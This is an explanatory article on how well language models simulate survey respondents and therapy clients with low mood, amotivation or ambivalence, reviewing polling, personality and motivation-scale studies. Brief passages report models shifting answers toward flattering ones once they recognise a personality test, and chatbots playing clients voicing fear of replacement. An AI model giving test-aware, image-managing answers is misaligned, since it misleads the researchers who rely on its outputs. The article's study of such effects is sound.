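# Can language models simulate amotivation, ambivalence and low mood?

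## Simulated respondents and what counts as a good simulation

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used these models as stand-ins for people. They have a model answer a questionnaire a thousand times, each time as a different person described to it, instead of sending the questionnaire to a thousand adults. The practice, sometimes called "silicon sampling", has spread from opinion polling to market research, education and the training of counsellors, where trainees can practise with a model playing the client.

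The people that language models simulate include students with no reason or intention to study (which psychologists call amotivation), drinkers in counselling who want both to stop and to carry on (ambivalence), and patients with depression. Commercial chatbots usually write in a cheerful, orderly way and push towards getting something done, so they may portray such people badly. Testing this requires knowing how a simulation works and deciding what counts as a good one.

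### From a persona to an answer

Every simulation starts from a persona, the text that tells the model whom to play. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used a typical persona for American respondents, a bulleted list of age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. They told the model that it was simulating one person with this profile, gave it a survey question with answer options, and asked for a single letter or number. In a second version, they asked for the probability that such a person would pick each option. A model that answers a questionnaire this way is a simulated respondent. When the persona contains rich information about one particular real person, researchers call the simulated respondent a "digital twin", as in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025).

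The other route is a conversation between the simulated client and a human or a second model. The persona is usually longer and includes a history, symptoms and a manner of speaking. Each reply depends on the persona and on everything said so far, so the portrayal can drift as the conversation goes on. Chen and colleagues' respondents could not drift in this way because every answer came from a fresh prompt.

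Small changes to the prompt affect the answers more than they should. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about a tenth of the answers to the American questions changed in both models they checked. Rewriting the bulleted profile as an ordinary sentence changed about 9 percent. Running an identical prompt twice changed only 1 to 3 percent, so chance alone doesn't explain these changes.

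Language models are trained in two stages. The first produces a base model, which learns only to predict text from an enormous body of writing and will continue whatever it is given, whether a suicide note or a shopping list. In the second, called post-training, developers use example answers and human or automated preferences to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and is meant to be useful. Many people suspect that post-training makes models worse at simulating gloomy or aimless personas, but Chen and colleagues tested only models that had been through both stages, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

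The question here is only about portraying a state, which is different from having it. An actor can play a depressed man without being depressed, and a model can produce a depressed student's answers whatever is or isn't happening inside it.

### Three standards of success

A researcher might write a persona for an invented student, Ruth, and ask a model to play her. Ruth is twenty, in the second year of a chemistry degree, and has been depressed since the autumn. She sleeps badly, has stopped going to lectures, and answers messages late or never.

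Plausibility is the easiest standard to apply to the simulation. Suppose someone asks Ruth how the course is going, and the model writes that she can't see the point of getting up for a nine o'clock lecture. The answer meets the standard if a reader who knows depressed students finds it believable. Clinicians apply the same standard when they rate the realism of a simulated patient's transcript. But the reader has no real Ruth to compare the answer with. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an opinion piece for political campaigners, Porter (2026) rightly argues that reasonable-sounding answers are more dangerous than absurd ones, which people would notice. Reasonable-sounding answers can pass for evidence even though no voter gave them.

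A harder standard compares groups. Suppose the researcher writes personas for 500 depressed students, has the model fill in a depression questionnaire for each, and compares the totals with those of 500 real depressed students. The averages should agree, and so should the spread, because some real students are mildly depressed and others severely. The same symptoms should also tend to occur together in the simulated students as in the real ones. A simulation can meet all these conditions even if no simulated student matches their real counterpart. If somebody shuffled the 500 real questionnaires among the 500 names, the average and the spread would stay the same, but nearly every individual record would be wrong. Researchers who have the real Ruth's answers can therefore apply a stricter test by checking whether the simulated Ruth gave the same ones.

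A simulation can also be judged on its behaviour over time. It meets this standard if it changes over a conversation, or over weeks, much as a real person in the same state would. For example, a student with low mood may feel better on Thursday because a friend came round, then feel low again by Monday. She may say she will email her tutor and not do it. Kind remarks, even several of them, seldom bring her out of this state.

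A model could pass the first of these tests and fail the others. Suppose the questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, the real students' totals range from 6 to 26, and every simulated student scores between 19 and 22. Each simulated questionnaire is plausible on its own, since a depressed student could score 20, but the scores vary too little, which is visible only across the whole set. Now suppose a trainee counsellor talks to the simulated Ruth for twenty minutes, and by the fourth sympathetic comment she is thanking the trainee and drawing up a revision timetable. A depressed student might say any one of her lines on some day, but Ruth reaches that point too quickly.

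### How well simulated respondents match real ones

Most of the general evidence is about how well models simulate groups or, by a stricter test, each person in a group, and it covers ordinary opinions more than moods. Still, it gives a sense of what to expect from a simulated respondent before low mood is added to the simulation.

Chen and colleagues took ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and sixteen from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Meta's Llama. Usefully, they compared the models with a simple lookup table that gave the most common answer among real people with the same combination of demographics. They built the table from half of the respondents and scored it on the other half, so that, like the models, it had to predict the answers of people it had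 not seen.

On the American questions, the table got 58.9 percent of individual answers right, and the best model tied with it. Logistic regression, an ordinary statistical model, reached 62.2 percent using the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, where many scales have ten points, the table got 38.8 percent right, while the four models got between 17 and 25 percent when asked for a single answer. The models still did worse than the table when near misses earned partial credit. For a 45-year-old woman from a given country, for example, a table of her compatriots' answers was a better guide to her answers than a model playing her.

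The same models did much better on whole groups, at least when the prompt asked for probabilities. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the simulated and real distributions of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On the American questions, the gaps were 0.011 to 0.023 when the prompt asked for probabilities, a very close match, and 0.056 to 0.090 when it asked for one answer. Anyone who checked only this measure would conclude that the simulation worked.

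What the figure hides is the structure inside the group. To get at that, the researchers used a standard statistic, eta-squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation in answers}}$$

The share of variation in answers explained by a person's group is 0 if knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer, and 1 if the group fully determines it. This share was almost always higher for simulated people than for real ones. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the simulated variation. On whether government should provide for everyone, the gap between people with different levels of education was 74 percentage points in the simulation, compared with less than 5 in reality. More capable models did no better, and Sonnet exaggerated group differences more than the smaller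 Haiku.

This result has the most obvious bearing on depression and amotivation. If the label "conservative" comes close to determining a simulated person's view of banks, the label "depressed" may come close to determining everything else about a simulated student. That is a guess by analogy, since only one of the ten American questions, on how happy the respondent is these days, is close to mood. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on subjects that included health and employment. Depending on the topic, the models either exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups, and on some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, they erased them. Overall, the models' group answers were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average, and they were worst for people with less education,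 lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Low mood is surely closer to lived experience than to party politics, so errors in simulating it may not always be exaggerations.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reached similar conclusions in a test of digital twins against its own kind of survey, published in September 2026. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were wrong especially often for Republicans and Black adults. In their chapter on replicating public opinion, they add that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, which is a milder form of the problem with the 500 identical Ruths.

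The polling firm Verasight has also published figures, though it sells surveys of humans and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that one simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic polls typically missed the margin by 8.3 points across fourteen races, compared with 6.4 points for averages of ordinary polls. The gap between questions in the first study suggests that a model does well where the answer has already appeared in print many times, which is a reason to distrust a good score on a famous question.

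### What richer information about a person adds

Thin personas might be the cause of all this. A list of seven demographic facts leaves out nearly everything that shapes a person's answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on this, and its latest version uses a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views. The participants also completed the General Social Survey and a personality inventory, took part in five experiments and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered again, so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person's answers were.

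Each simulation then received some of this material, but never the answer it had to predict. The table shows the share of General Social Survey answers that the simulations predicted correctly.

| What the prediction rested on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The participant's other survey answers | 69.3% |
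| The interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics alone, a much newer model than any in Chen and colleagues' benchmark was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. It did no better with a paragraph people had written about themselves, which is a concern for anyone who builds a simulated client from a paragraph. Using the interview and survey answers together was a large gain, closing about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's consistency with their own answers. Park and colleagues went a little further, to 75.2 percent, by training a smaller open model on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the questions being tested.

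Rich material also made the simulated group more like the real one. Park and colleagues measured eight known distortions, including answers that vary too little, items that correlate too strongly and experimental effects that are too large. Using the interview and survey together closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between simulations based on demographics and the real participants. It closed 57 percent of the gap in variation, so much of the sameness remained. The correlation between predicted personality scores and participants' own scores also rose from 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 for participants' agreement with themselves.

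The economic games were the exception, because knowing more about the person did not make the simulation more accurate. Participants decided how much money to share, entrust or contribute, so the researchers could observe choices with consequences instead of opinions. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interview and survey combined, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to whatever choice would earn the most, and adding the two-hour interview did not change this. A few choices in a game are very different from a term of missed lectures, but they are the closest this study comes to measuring conduct.

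## Positive, coherent and goal-directed output are three different tendencies

A language model's output can be too positive, too coherent or too goal-directed. Each fault can occur without the others, and each spoils the portrayal of a different sort of person. The common complaint that chatbots are too upbeat to play a depressed person conflates several of these faults. In Park and colleagues' economic games, for example, the simulated players stayed too close to whichever choice earned the most, an error that concerns goals and has little to do with cheerfulness.

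### How to measure each tendency

Positive output concerns valence, which is how positive or negative a feeling or text is. A crude but repeatable way to measure valence in text is to look up each word in a dictionary of happiness ratings and average the ratings. For questionnaires, researchers can average the scores on items about mood. Neither average means much without a comparison with real people in the same state, because a model simulating an optimist should produce happy text.

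Coherent output needs more than one measure. Consistency within a person is how well someone's answers fit together, and psychologists usually gauge it with Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire of $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\text{sum of the variances of the items}}{\text{variance of the total score}}\right)$$

Alpha comes close to 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the rest. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), it averaged 0.87 for language models and 0.75 for humans. Some of that gap probably comes from people misreading items or losing concentration, and a simulation of a bored person should reproduce such lapses.

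The spread of scores in a group measures how similar its members are. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) shows why alpha cannot replace this measure. On questionnaires about computers and mobile devices, the simulated respondents' total scores had only about half the variance of the human ones, yet alpha was near 0.94, almost the same as for humans. Alpha depends on the ratio of the summed item variances to the variance of the total score. Both were smaller than in the human data by nearly the same proportion, so the ratio barely changed.

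Stability over time is also a separate property. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three families of models the demographics and politics of real American respondents. The simulated people's answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Two common remedies are to add a backstory and to make the output more random. With the open model Qwen, these weakened the correlations, but the simulated people then contradicted themselves when they answered the same question twice. Their reliability was 33 to 59 percent of that of humans who answered again after ten days. People with mixed opinions usually still hold them a week later, and random answers do not reproduce that stability.

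To measure goal-directed output, a researcher could count the turns in which a simulated client sets a goal, proposes a plan, accepts a suggestion or declares the problem solved, and compare the share with transcripts of real clients. On a questionnaire, the nearest equivalent is how often the simulated respondent claims to have a reason for acting. Emotional tone doesn't show whether a turn is goal-directed. "I feel wretched, so I've booked the doctor for Tuesday" includes a plan despite its negative tone, and a cheerful turn can be aimless, as in "Lovely afternoon, I might just sit here".

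### Four people who need different portrayals

Joan is a cheerful striver who is training for a half marathon, learning Italian, and telling everyone about both. Positive, coherent and goal-directed output all suit her, so playing her well is little evidence that a model can play anyone else. The most likely fault is too little variety, such as five hundred simulated strivers who are all training for half marathons.

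Harold is a consistent pessimist who expects the worst of his knee, his pension and the weather. A model's tendency towards positive output would make him less convincing by having him find a bright side. Its tendency to keep a person coherent would help, because once the persona has made him gloomy, each gloomy answer fits the one before. Its tendency towards goal-directed output does less damage than it might, since a pessimist can listen to every plan and explain why it won't work.

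Callum, a bored student with no strong feelings, is close to amotivation. He is taking business studies because he had to take something, and if anyone asks how it is going he says "fine". Positive output is a minor problem in simulating him, and an instruction to be gloomier would only make him depressed, which he isn't. The tendency towards goals would distort him most, because the model would give him a secret passion for game design or a plan to change course. Coherence could also distort him if the model turned his boredom into a theme and had him explain it in full paragraphs, when he would actually tick the same box all the way down a questionnaire.

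Models seem unlikely to give the same answer to every item, even when the persona calls for it. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, 69 percent of the 374 people who had not used the internet in the past month gave the lowest answer to every item about computers, but none of the 25 simulated people with the same description did. The real people's identical answers reflected a lack of computer skills rather than boredom, but boredom can produce the same pattern.

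Denise smokes, and she both wants and does not want to quit. Her father died of emphysema, but the cigarette by the back door is the only ten minutes of the day she has to herself. She would agree that she wants to stop this month and also that she would miss smoking too much, and she would mean both. This is ambivalence, and a model that makes her answers consistent has to drop one side of it. Its tendency towards goals then determines which side it drops, and she ends up with a date for quitting. Answers in the middle of the scale wouldn't capture her ambivalence either, because someone who had never thought about smoking could score the same.

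If the three tendencies are separate, Harold should be easier to simulate than Callum or Denise. The model's main error with Harold is making him too positive. A persona can correct this by saying that he is gloomy, and the model's tendency to be consistent then keeps him gloomy. No equally simple instruction works for the other two. For Callum, the model has to leave out reasons and plans that it would normally supply, and for Denise, it has to keep two conflicting answers. The prediction would fail if models matched real ambivalent smokers as closely as they matched real pessimists.

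An easier simulation can still be inaccurate. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and had them invent a person to match each one. The researchers then raised neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad, to its maximum and left the other traits alone. With GPT-4o, the share of invented people with progressive politics rose from 35 to 48 percent, and the LGBTQ+ share rose from 30 to 40 percent. A simulated Harold might therefore be convincingly miserable but also have stereotyped characteristics that nobody asked for.

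### Generated people are more positive than real ones

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compares how seven models and real people answered 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. The models answered in eight personas, such as a woman, a Buddhist or a supporter of a particular party, and the people identified with the same descriptions. Scored with a dictionary that rates words from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy), the models' answers averaged 5.99 and the human answers 5.60.

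The models used "harmony", "freedom" and "support" more often than people did, and "violence", "failure" and "corruption" less often. Prama and colleagues call this a "Pollyanna Principle", after the cheerful heroine of a children's novel. The difference is real but hard to measure, because "liberation" also counted as a happy word and several questions concerned Bangladesh's Liberation War. Naming the war could have raised an answer's score even if the answer wasn't cheerful. The personas also didn't include a mood, so the results show what models do by default and don't settle whether they can be gloomy on request.

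A second comparison, in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used personality scores instead of wording. The researchers gave the model DeepSeek basic census facts about 600 people. DeepSeek invented the rest of each person's life, then took a 120-item test of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) as that person. The researchers compared the average scores at each age with human averages. The simulated people scored far too high on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and much too low on neuroticism at every age. The researchers call the overall pattern "overly positive".

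Part of this excess came from how the personas were written rather than how they were played. When Bai and colleagues replaced the characters DeepSeek had invented with characters from human-written fiction, the distance from the human neuroticism curve fell from 32.2 to 4.9. Telling the model not to sound idealised had reduced it only to 26.5. Characters in novels are not a random sample of the public, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, if a researcher has a model both write and play the patients, positivity can enter at either step. Another prompt also brought neuroticism closer to human levels, but it asked for characters with goals and stories with a resolution, so it would be no use for Callum.

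### Socially desirable answers

People often give interviewers answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. This overlaps with positivity because calm, friendly people make a good impression, but unhappy answers can make a good impression too. For example, Denise would sound unhappy but respectable if she said she was ashamed of smoking and desperate to stop.

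*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) is the classic demonstration in language models. Models took a 100-item Big Five test in batches of different sizes. As the batches grew from one question to twenty, GPT-4's scores moved towards the socially desirable end of every trait, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. When shown five questions, GPT-4 recognised that they came from a personality test more than 90 percent of the time. Telling it in the prompt that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five questions. However, GPT-4 was answering without a persona, and it is now several generations old.

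More recent tests have used personas. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) had three models answer American election-survey questions as 5,441 invented respondents. It measured their lean towards the socially approved answer on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the same lean as real respondents. On average, all three models leaned further towards the approved answer than real respondents did, by 0.117 to 0.224, but not on every question. The larger Llama model, for example, supported gay marriage less often than real Americans did. Whenever a question had an approved answer, it was also the more left-wing one, so some of the lean may be political.

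*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 50 personas with preset Big Five scores. Each persona answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted towards the admired end of every trait, for a total of 45 shifts. When the models had to choose between pairs of equally flattering statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. This shows how easily an instruction to look good changes answers on rating scales, but not how far answers drift without one.

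The honest answers matter more for Harold. They mostly correlated well with the assigned profiles, so personas with high neuroticism tended to score as more neurotic than the others. This supports the idea that a persona can shift valence, but less strongly than it seems to, because the correlation would be just as high if every persona came out half a point too cheerful.

The same tendency appears when models judge other people. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked Germans how socially close they could imagine being to various invented people. Unemployment lowered their ratings more than anything else. One post-trained Llama model, by contrast, gave unemployed people its most favourable ratings. Across eleven models, the tendency to give socially approved answers was strongest in post-trained models.

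Scores that models give without a persona need careful interpretation. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked at pairs of opposite items such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Someone who strongly agrees with both shows a preference for one end of the scale, whatever their level of worry. Such preferences accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in Big Five answers between 56 post-trained models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between humans. Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so a trained habit of pleasing people can't fully explain these preferences. On a questionnaire whose items all point the same way, such a preference could make a model look either serene or ill, and its answers would look coherent in both cases.

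### Chatbots as therapy clients

A widely publicised experiment seems to contradict this evidence of positivity. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025; expanded July 2026) reports that chatbots described their training as a chaotic childhood. Dolan (2026) covered the experiment for a psychology news site in September 2026, in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*. The researchers played the therapist, asked standard questions about early life, work and relationships, and offered plenty of reassurance, but never suggested a traumatic past.

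Gemini's responses as the client described the people who corrected it as "Strict Parents" and mentioned "Algorithmic Scar Tissue". ChatGPT's responses described shame at having misled someone, and Grok's described lasting hesitation after its early training. Claude declined to play the client.

These stories are negative, and they are coherent as stories. Khadangi and colleagues coded the answers for eleven recurring themes, including punishment, vigilance and fear of replacement. The first answer in a session contained 2.33 themes on average. That number rose during sessions where the chatbot could see its earlier answers, and fell slightly when each question came in a fresh chat. The mix of themes was nearly the same across the three model families, with similarity scores of 0.947 to 0.971, where 1 means identical. Some of that similarity comes from the method, since all three answered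 the same questions and had their answers coded for the same themes. The question that drew the most themes was about how the client related to "the people who evaluate or rely on you", which more or less prompts a chatbot to discuss its training.

The questionnaire scores are much less consistent. At the end of 100 sessions, the researchers gave the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire with totals from 0 to 21. The average was 13.1 after a warm therapist and 14.0 after one who used cognitive therapy techniques, both in the range that doctors call moderate anxiety in humans. It was 0.04 after a neutral interviewer and 0 after one who kept an emotional distance. The models recognised the questionnaire in every session, so recognising a test does not always lead to healthy answers, although the results from GPT-4 might suggest that it does. All seven items ask about symptoms, so a high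 score could reflect either anxiety or a preference for high numbers. The same families of models also scored fairly low on neuroticism in a separate Big Five test, which is odd given the high anxiety scores.

A real client might well admit more to a kind therapist than to a brisk one, but would be unlikely to go from moderate anxiety to none. The chatbots told a consistent story, but their level of distress varied. The result is mildly encouraging for Harold because it shows that commercial models can produce sustained gloom without being told to. The evidence is indirect, since the models were speaking as themselves and the researchers had no human clients to compare them with. It is even less useful for Callum and Denise. The chatbots' story explained every present difficulty by an early injury, whereas Callum has no reasons to give. The researchers also didn't count plans or solutions,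 so we don't know whether these unhappy clients were also working towards recovery.

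## Amotivation and the Academic Motivation Scale

Amotivation, the state closest to Callum's, is a concept from self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed to explain why people act. The theory ranks motives by how far a person has made them their own. Intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, is at one end. Several kinds of extrinsic motivation follow, in which the activity is a means to something else. A student may stay in a degree because she values the career it leads to (identified regulation), would be ashamed to drop out (introjected regulation), or wants the salary (external regulation).

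Amotivation is the absence of all these motives. An amotivated student doesn't intend to study, or studies mechanically without knowing why. According to the theory, this can happen because the student sees no value in the work, feels incapable of it, or doesn't expect it to achieve anything.

The usual questionnaire for students is the Academic Motivation Scale, which Vallerand and colleagues published in English in 1992. Students are asked why they go to college and rate 28 possible answers from 1 to 7 by how well each fits them. The answers form seven subscales of four items each. Three subscales cover kinds of intrinsic motivation (to know, to accomplish and to experience stimulation), three cover kinds of extrinsic motivation, and one covers amotivation. A student who agrees with the amotivation items is admitting to having no good reason for going to college.

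Several other states look like amotivation from the outside. A student who hates accountancy and attends only because her parents pay her rent is externally motivated. She has very little intrinsic motivation, but she could say at once why she is there. Boredom is a feeling about what is happening now, so a medical student who is set on becoming a surgeon can still be bored through an hour of biochemistry. Apathy, as clinicians use the word, is a loss of interest and initiative across much of life. Amotivation concerns one activity, so Callum might still get up at six on a Saturday to play football.

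Loss of pleasure is also different from amotivation. A man who no longer enjoys his choir but goes because it is short of tenors still has a reason to go. Depression can include all of these states, along with poor sleep, guilt and low mood, but it doesn't have to include amotivation. Ruth, the depressed chemistry student, can't see the point of a nine o'clock lecture, while another equally depressed student may be desperate to pass. Disengagement is behaviour, such as missing lectures or giving one-word replies, and can follow from any of these states. A model that plays Callum as a sad student, or as one who is only in it for the money, has therefore simulated a different state from his.

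### An experiment with 2,000 invented students

In October 2025, a researcher reported an experiment on whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could produce realistic answers to the Academic Motivation Scale. GPT-4o first wrote 2,000 student personas in batches of 20. For each persona, the researcher asked for an age between 18 and 25, a gender, and three sentences about the student's academic personality, learning style and motivation. The prompt included one example, a 20-year-old woman who loves working with others, draws concept maps and gets anxious in exams. The researcher set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1 to make the personas vary.

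GPT-4o then received each persona with the full text of the 28 items and an instruction to return only 28 whole numbers. This time the temperature was 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible. GPT-4o completed the questionnaire once for each persona, giving all the answers in a single reply.

The researcher used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the answers fit the scale's intended structure. This method assumes that each item reflects one underlying trait plus some error, and estimates how well seven such traits reproduce the correlations between the 28 items. The overall fit was borderline. The CFI was 0.908, where 1 is perfect and many researchers want at least 0.90, and the RMSEA was 0.082, where 0 is perfect and values above about 0.08 are mediocre. A separate analysis also pointed to seven factors, but the first was much larger than the others, so much of the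 variation between the invented students was along a single dimension.

Factor loadings measure how strongly answers to each item follow the trait. The loadings for intrinsic motivation to know ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. Those for the amotivation items varied much more.

| Item | What a student who agrees is admitting | Loading | Variance explained by the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not knowing why, and feeling that school wastes their time | 0.73 | 53% |
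| 12 | Having had good reasons once, but now doubting whether to carry on | 0.35 | 12% |
| 19 | Seeing no reason to go, and not caring | 0.83 | 69% |
| 26 | Not knowing, and failing to understand what they are doing there | 0.32 | 10% |

The researcher concluded that GPT-4o simulates positive kinds of motivation more consistently than disengaged states, and tentatively suggested that this is because the model tends to produce positive, coherent and goal-directed output. The loadings are weak evidence for this explanation, though many people who have used chatbots would find it believable.

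### What a loading can show

In a factor analysis with standardised scores, a person's answer $x$ to an item depends on their level of the trait $F$ and on an error $e$ that is unrelated to the trait:

$$x = \lambda F + e, \qquad \lambda^2 + \operatorname{Var}(e) = 1$$

The square of an item's loading, $\lambda$, is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, and is listed in the last column of the table. The gap between items 19 and 26 is larger than it looks from their loadings, since the trait explains 69 percent of the variation in one and 10 percent in the other.

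A loading doesn't measure how high or low the answers are. If GPT-4o had added two points to every student's answer to item 26, the loading would have stayed at 0.32. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o made the invented students too motivated, because that would require comparing their average amotivation scores with those of real students, and it had no human sample.

The explanation also combines tendencies that predict different results. A model that makes people too coherent should produce loadings that are too high, because every amotivation item would follow from the same idea of the student. That fits the results for intrinsic motivation better than those for amotivation. The four loadings for intrinsic motivation to know imply a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.94, while the four amotivation loadings imply about 0.63. In the 1992 tests of the English scale, Vallerand and colleagues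 found an average alpha of about 0.81 across the seven subscales. Human figures vary between samples, and an average over subscales is only a rough basis for comparison, but it suggests that GPT-4o's answers are less consistent than students' on amotivation and more consistent on intrinsic motivation to know. Loadings of 0.95 are not a sign of success if real students are less consistent than that.

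Item 19 is the bluntest statement of amotivation on the scale, and it had the highest loading of the four amotivation items. If GPT-4o couldn't represent a student who doesn't care, it should have done worst on this item. A student who agrees with item 12 once had reasons and hasn't yet decided to leave, which is closer to doubt or ambivalence than to having no reason at all. An anxious, hard-working student might well agree with item 12 and be shocked by item 19, so the separation of the two items in GPT-4o's responses may be reasonable.

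This explanation doesn't work for item 26, which is about as plain as item 5. GPT-4o may have taken "understand" to refer to difficulty with the coursework, but that is a guess. One of the cheerful items also had a low loading. Item 4, which concerns the intense feelings of sharing one's ideas with others, loaded at 0.42, while the other three stimulation items loaded between 0.90 and 0.98. That one low loading isn't good evidence that GPT-4o struggles to simulate enthusiasm. Uneven loadings within a subscale probably have more to do with the wording of particular items than with GPT-4o's ability to simulate a type of person.

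### Whether any of the students were amotivated

The prompt that produced the personas didn't ask for amotivated students, and its one example was a keen student. The researcher sorted the 2,000 descriptions into three groups by the similarity of their wording. One group scored high on intrinsic motivation, one was moderate on most things, and the third was slightly more interested in external rewards. Amotivation scores differed between the groups, but none was clearly a group of students like Callum. GPT-4o may have written very few such students. Bai and colleagues found that much of the excess positivity in their simulations came from the characters the model had invented, and the same could be true here.

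A shortage of amotivated students would lower the loadings even if GPT-4o could play such a student perfectly. A bathroom scale that is wrong by up to a kilo will rank adults well and newborn babies badly, because the babies differ so little in weight. In the same way, suppose that the spread of a trait (its standard deviation) shrinks to a fraction $k$ of what it was, while the error in each item stays the same. The new loading is

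$$\lambda' = \frac{k\lambda}{\sqrt{k^2\lambda^2 + 1 - \lambda^2}}$$

With an original loading of 0.80 and a spread of 30 percent, the new loading is $0.24/\sqrt{0.0576 + 0.36}$, or about 0.37, which is close to the values for items 12 and 26. Psychologists call this problem restricted range. It also arises with human samples, for example when a study of amotivation recruits only students who attended class.

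But restricted range can't explain the whole result, because it lowers all four loadings and item 19 still reached 0.83. If a reduction in spread to 30 percent had lowered that item's loading to 0.83, the loading must have started at 0.98, which would be extraordinary for a questionnaire item. The error may also have shrunk with the trait, since GPT-4o answered at temperature 0. The most likely explanation is a mixture of too few amotivated personas and two items that GPT-4o read differently from the others. A new run could test this by making several hundred of the personas amotivated and comparing the averages, spreads and loadings with those of real students.

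The experiment cites Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025) as earlier evidence that models default to positive and goal-directed answers. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes that work as a test of six models on college algebra, in which the models' answers varied less than the students' did. This supports the idea that simulated people are too alike, but it isn't evidence about whether they are too cheerful, because algebra answers don't express mood.

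### Five models on a learning questionnaire

Vogelsmeier and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which gives some idea of how GPT-4o compares with other models. Five models each simulated 1,000 students filling in the Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire, whose 44 items cover motivation, test anxiety and study habits. The models made up a name, age, country, field of study and other background details for each student, but the researchers didn't specify how motivated any student was. The questionnaire has no amotivation subscale, so the nearest equivalent is a very low score on intrinsic value, which measures how interesting and important students find the course. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, with standard deviations in brackets.

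| Model | Intrinsic value | Test anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.07 (0.55) | 3.73 (0.66) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.92 (0.82) | 4.50 (1.11) |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 5.55 (1.64) | 3.50 (1.85) |
| Mistral Large | 5.55 (0.85) | 3.71 (0.81) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.10 (1.50) | 4.31 (1.54) |

By default, GPT-4o produced students who nearly all value their courses. An answer of 3, which suggests that a student finds the course rather pointless, would be more than five standard deviations below GPT-4o's average, but only about one and a half below Gemini's. Gemini also produced 98 students whose intrinsic value scores were outliers, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. These scores were presumably low, since the average is too near the top of the scale to leave much room above it. A shortage of uninterested students could therefore plausibly explain the result of the GPT-4o experiment, but not all language models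 have this shortage. However, GPT-4o's students were moderately anxious about tests, so the model didn't make everyone content.

There is again no human sample, so we can't say with any confidence that an average of 6.07 is too high, and the factor structure is hard to interpret. Vogelsmeier and colleagues tried the four- and five-factor structures that earlier human research best supports, but neither fitted any language model's responses well (CFI 0.71 to 0.83). However, human studies of this questionnaire also disagree about its structure, and one found eight factors.

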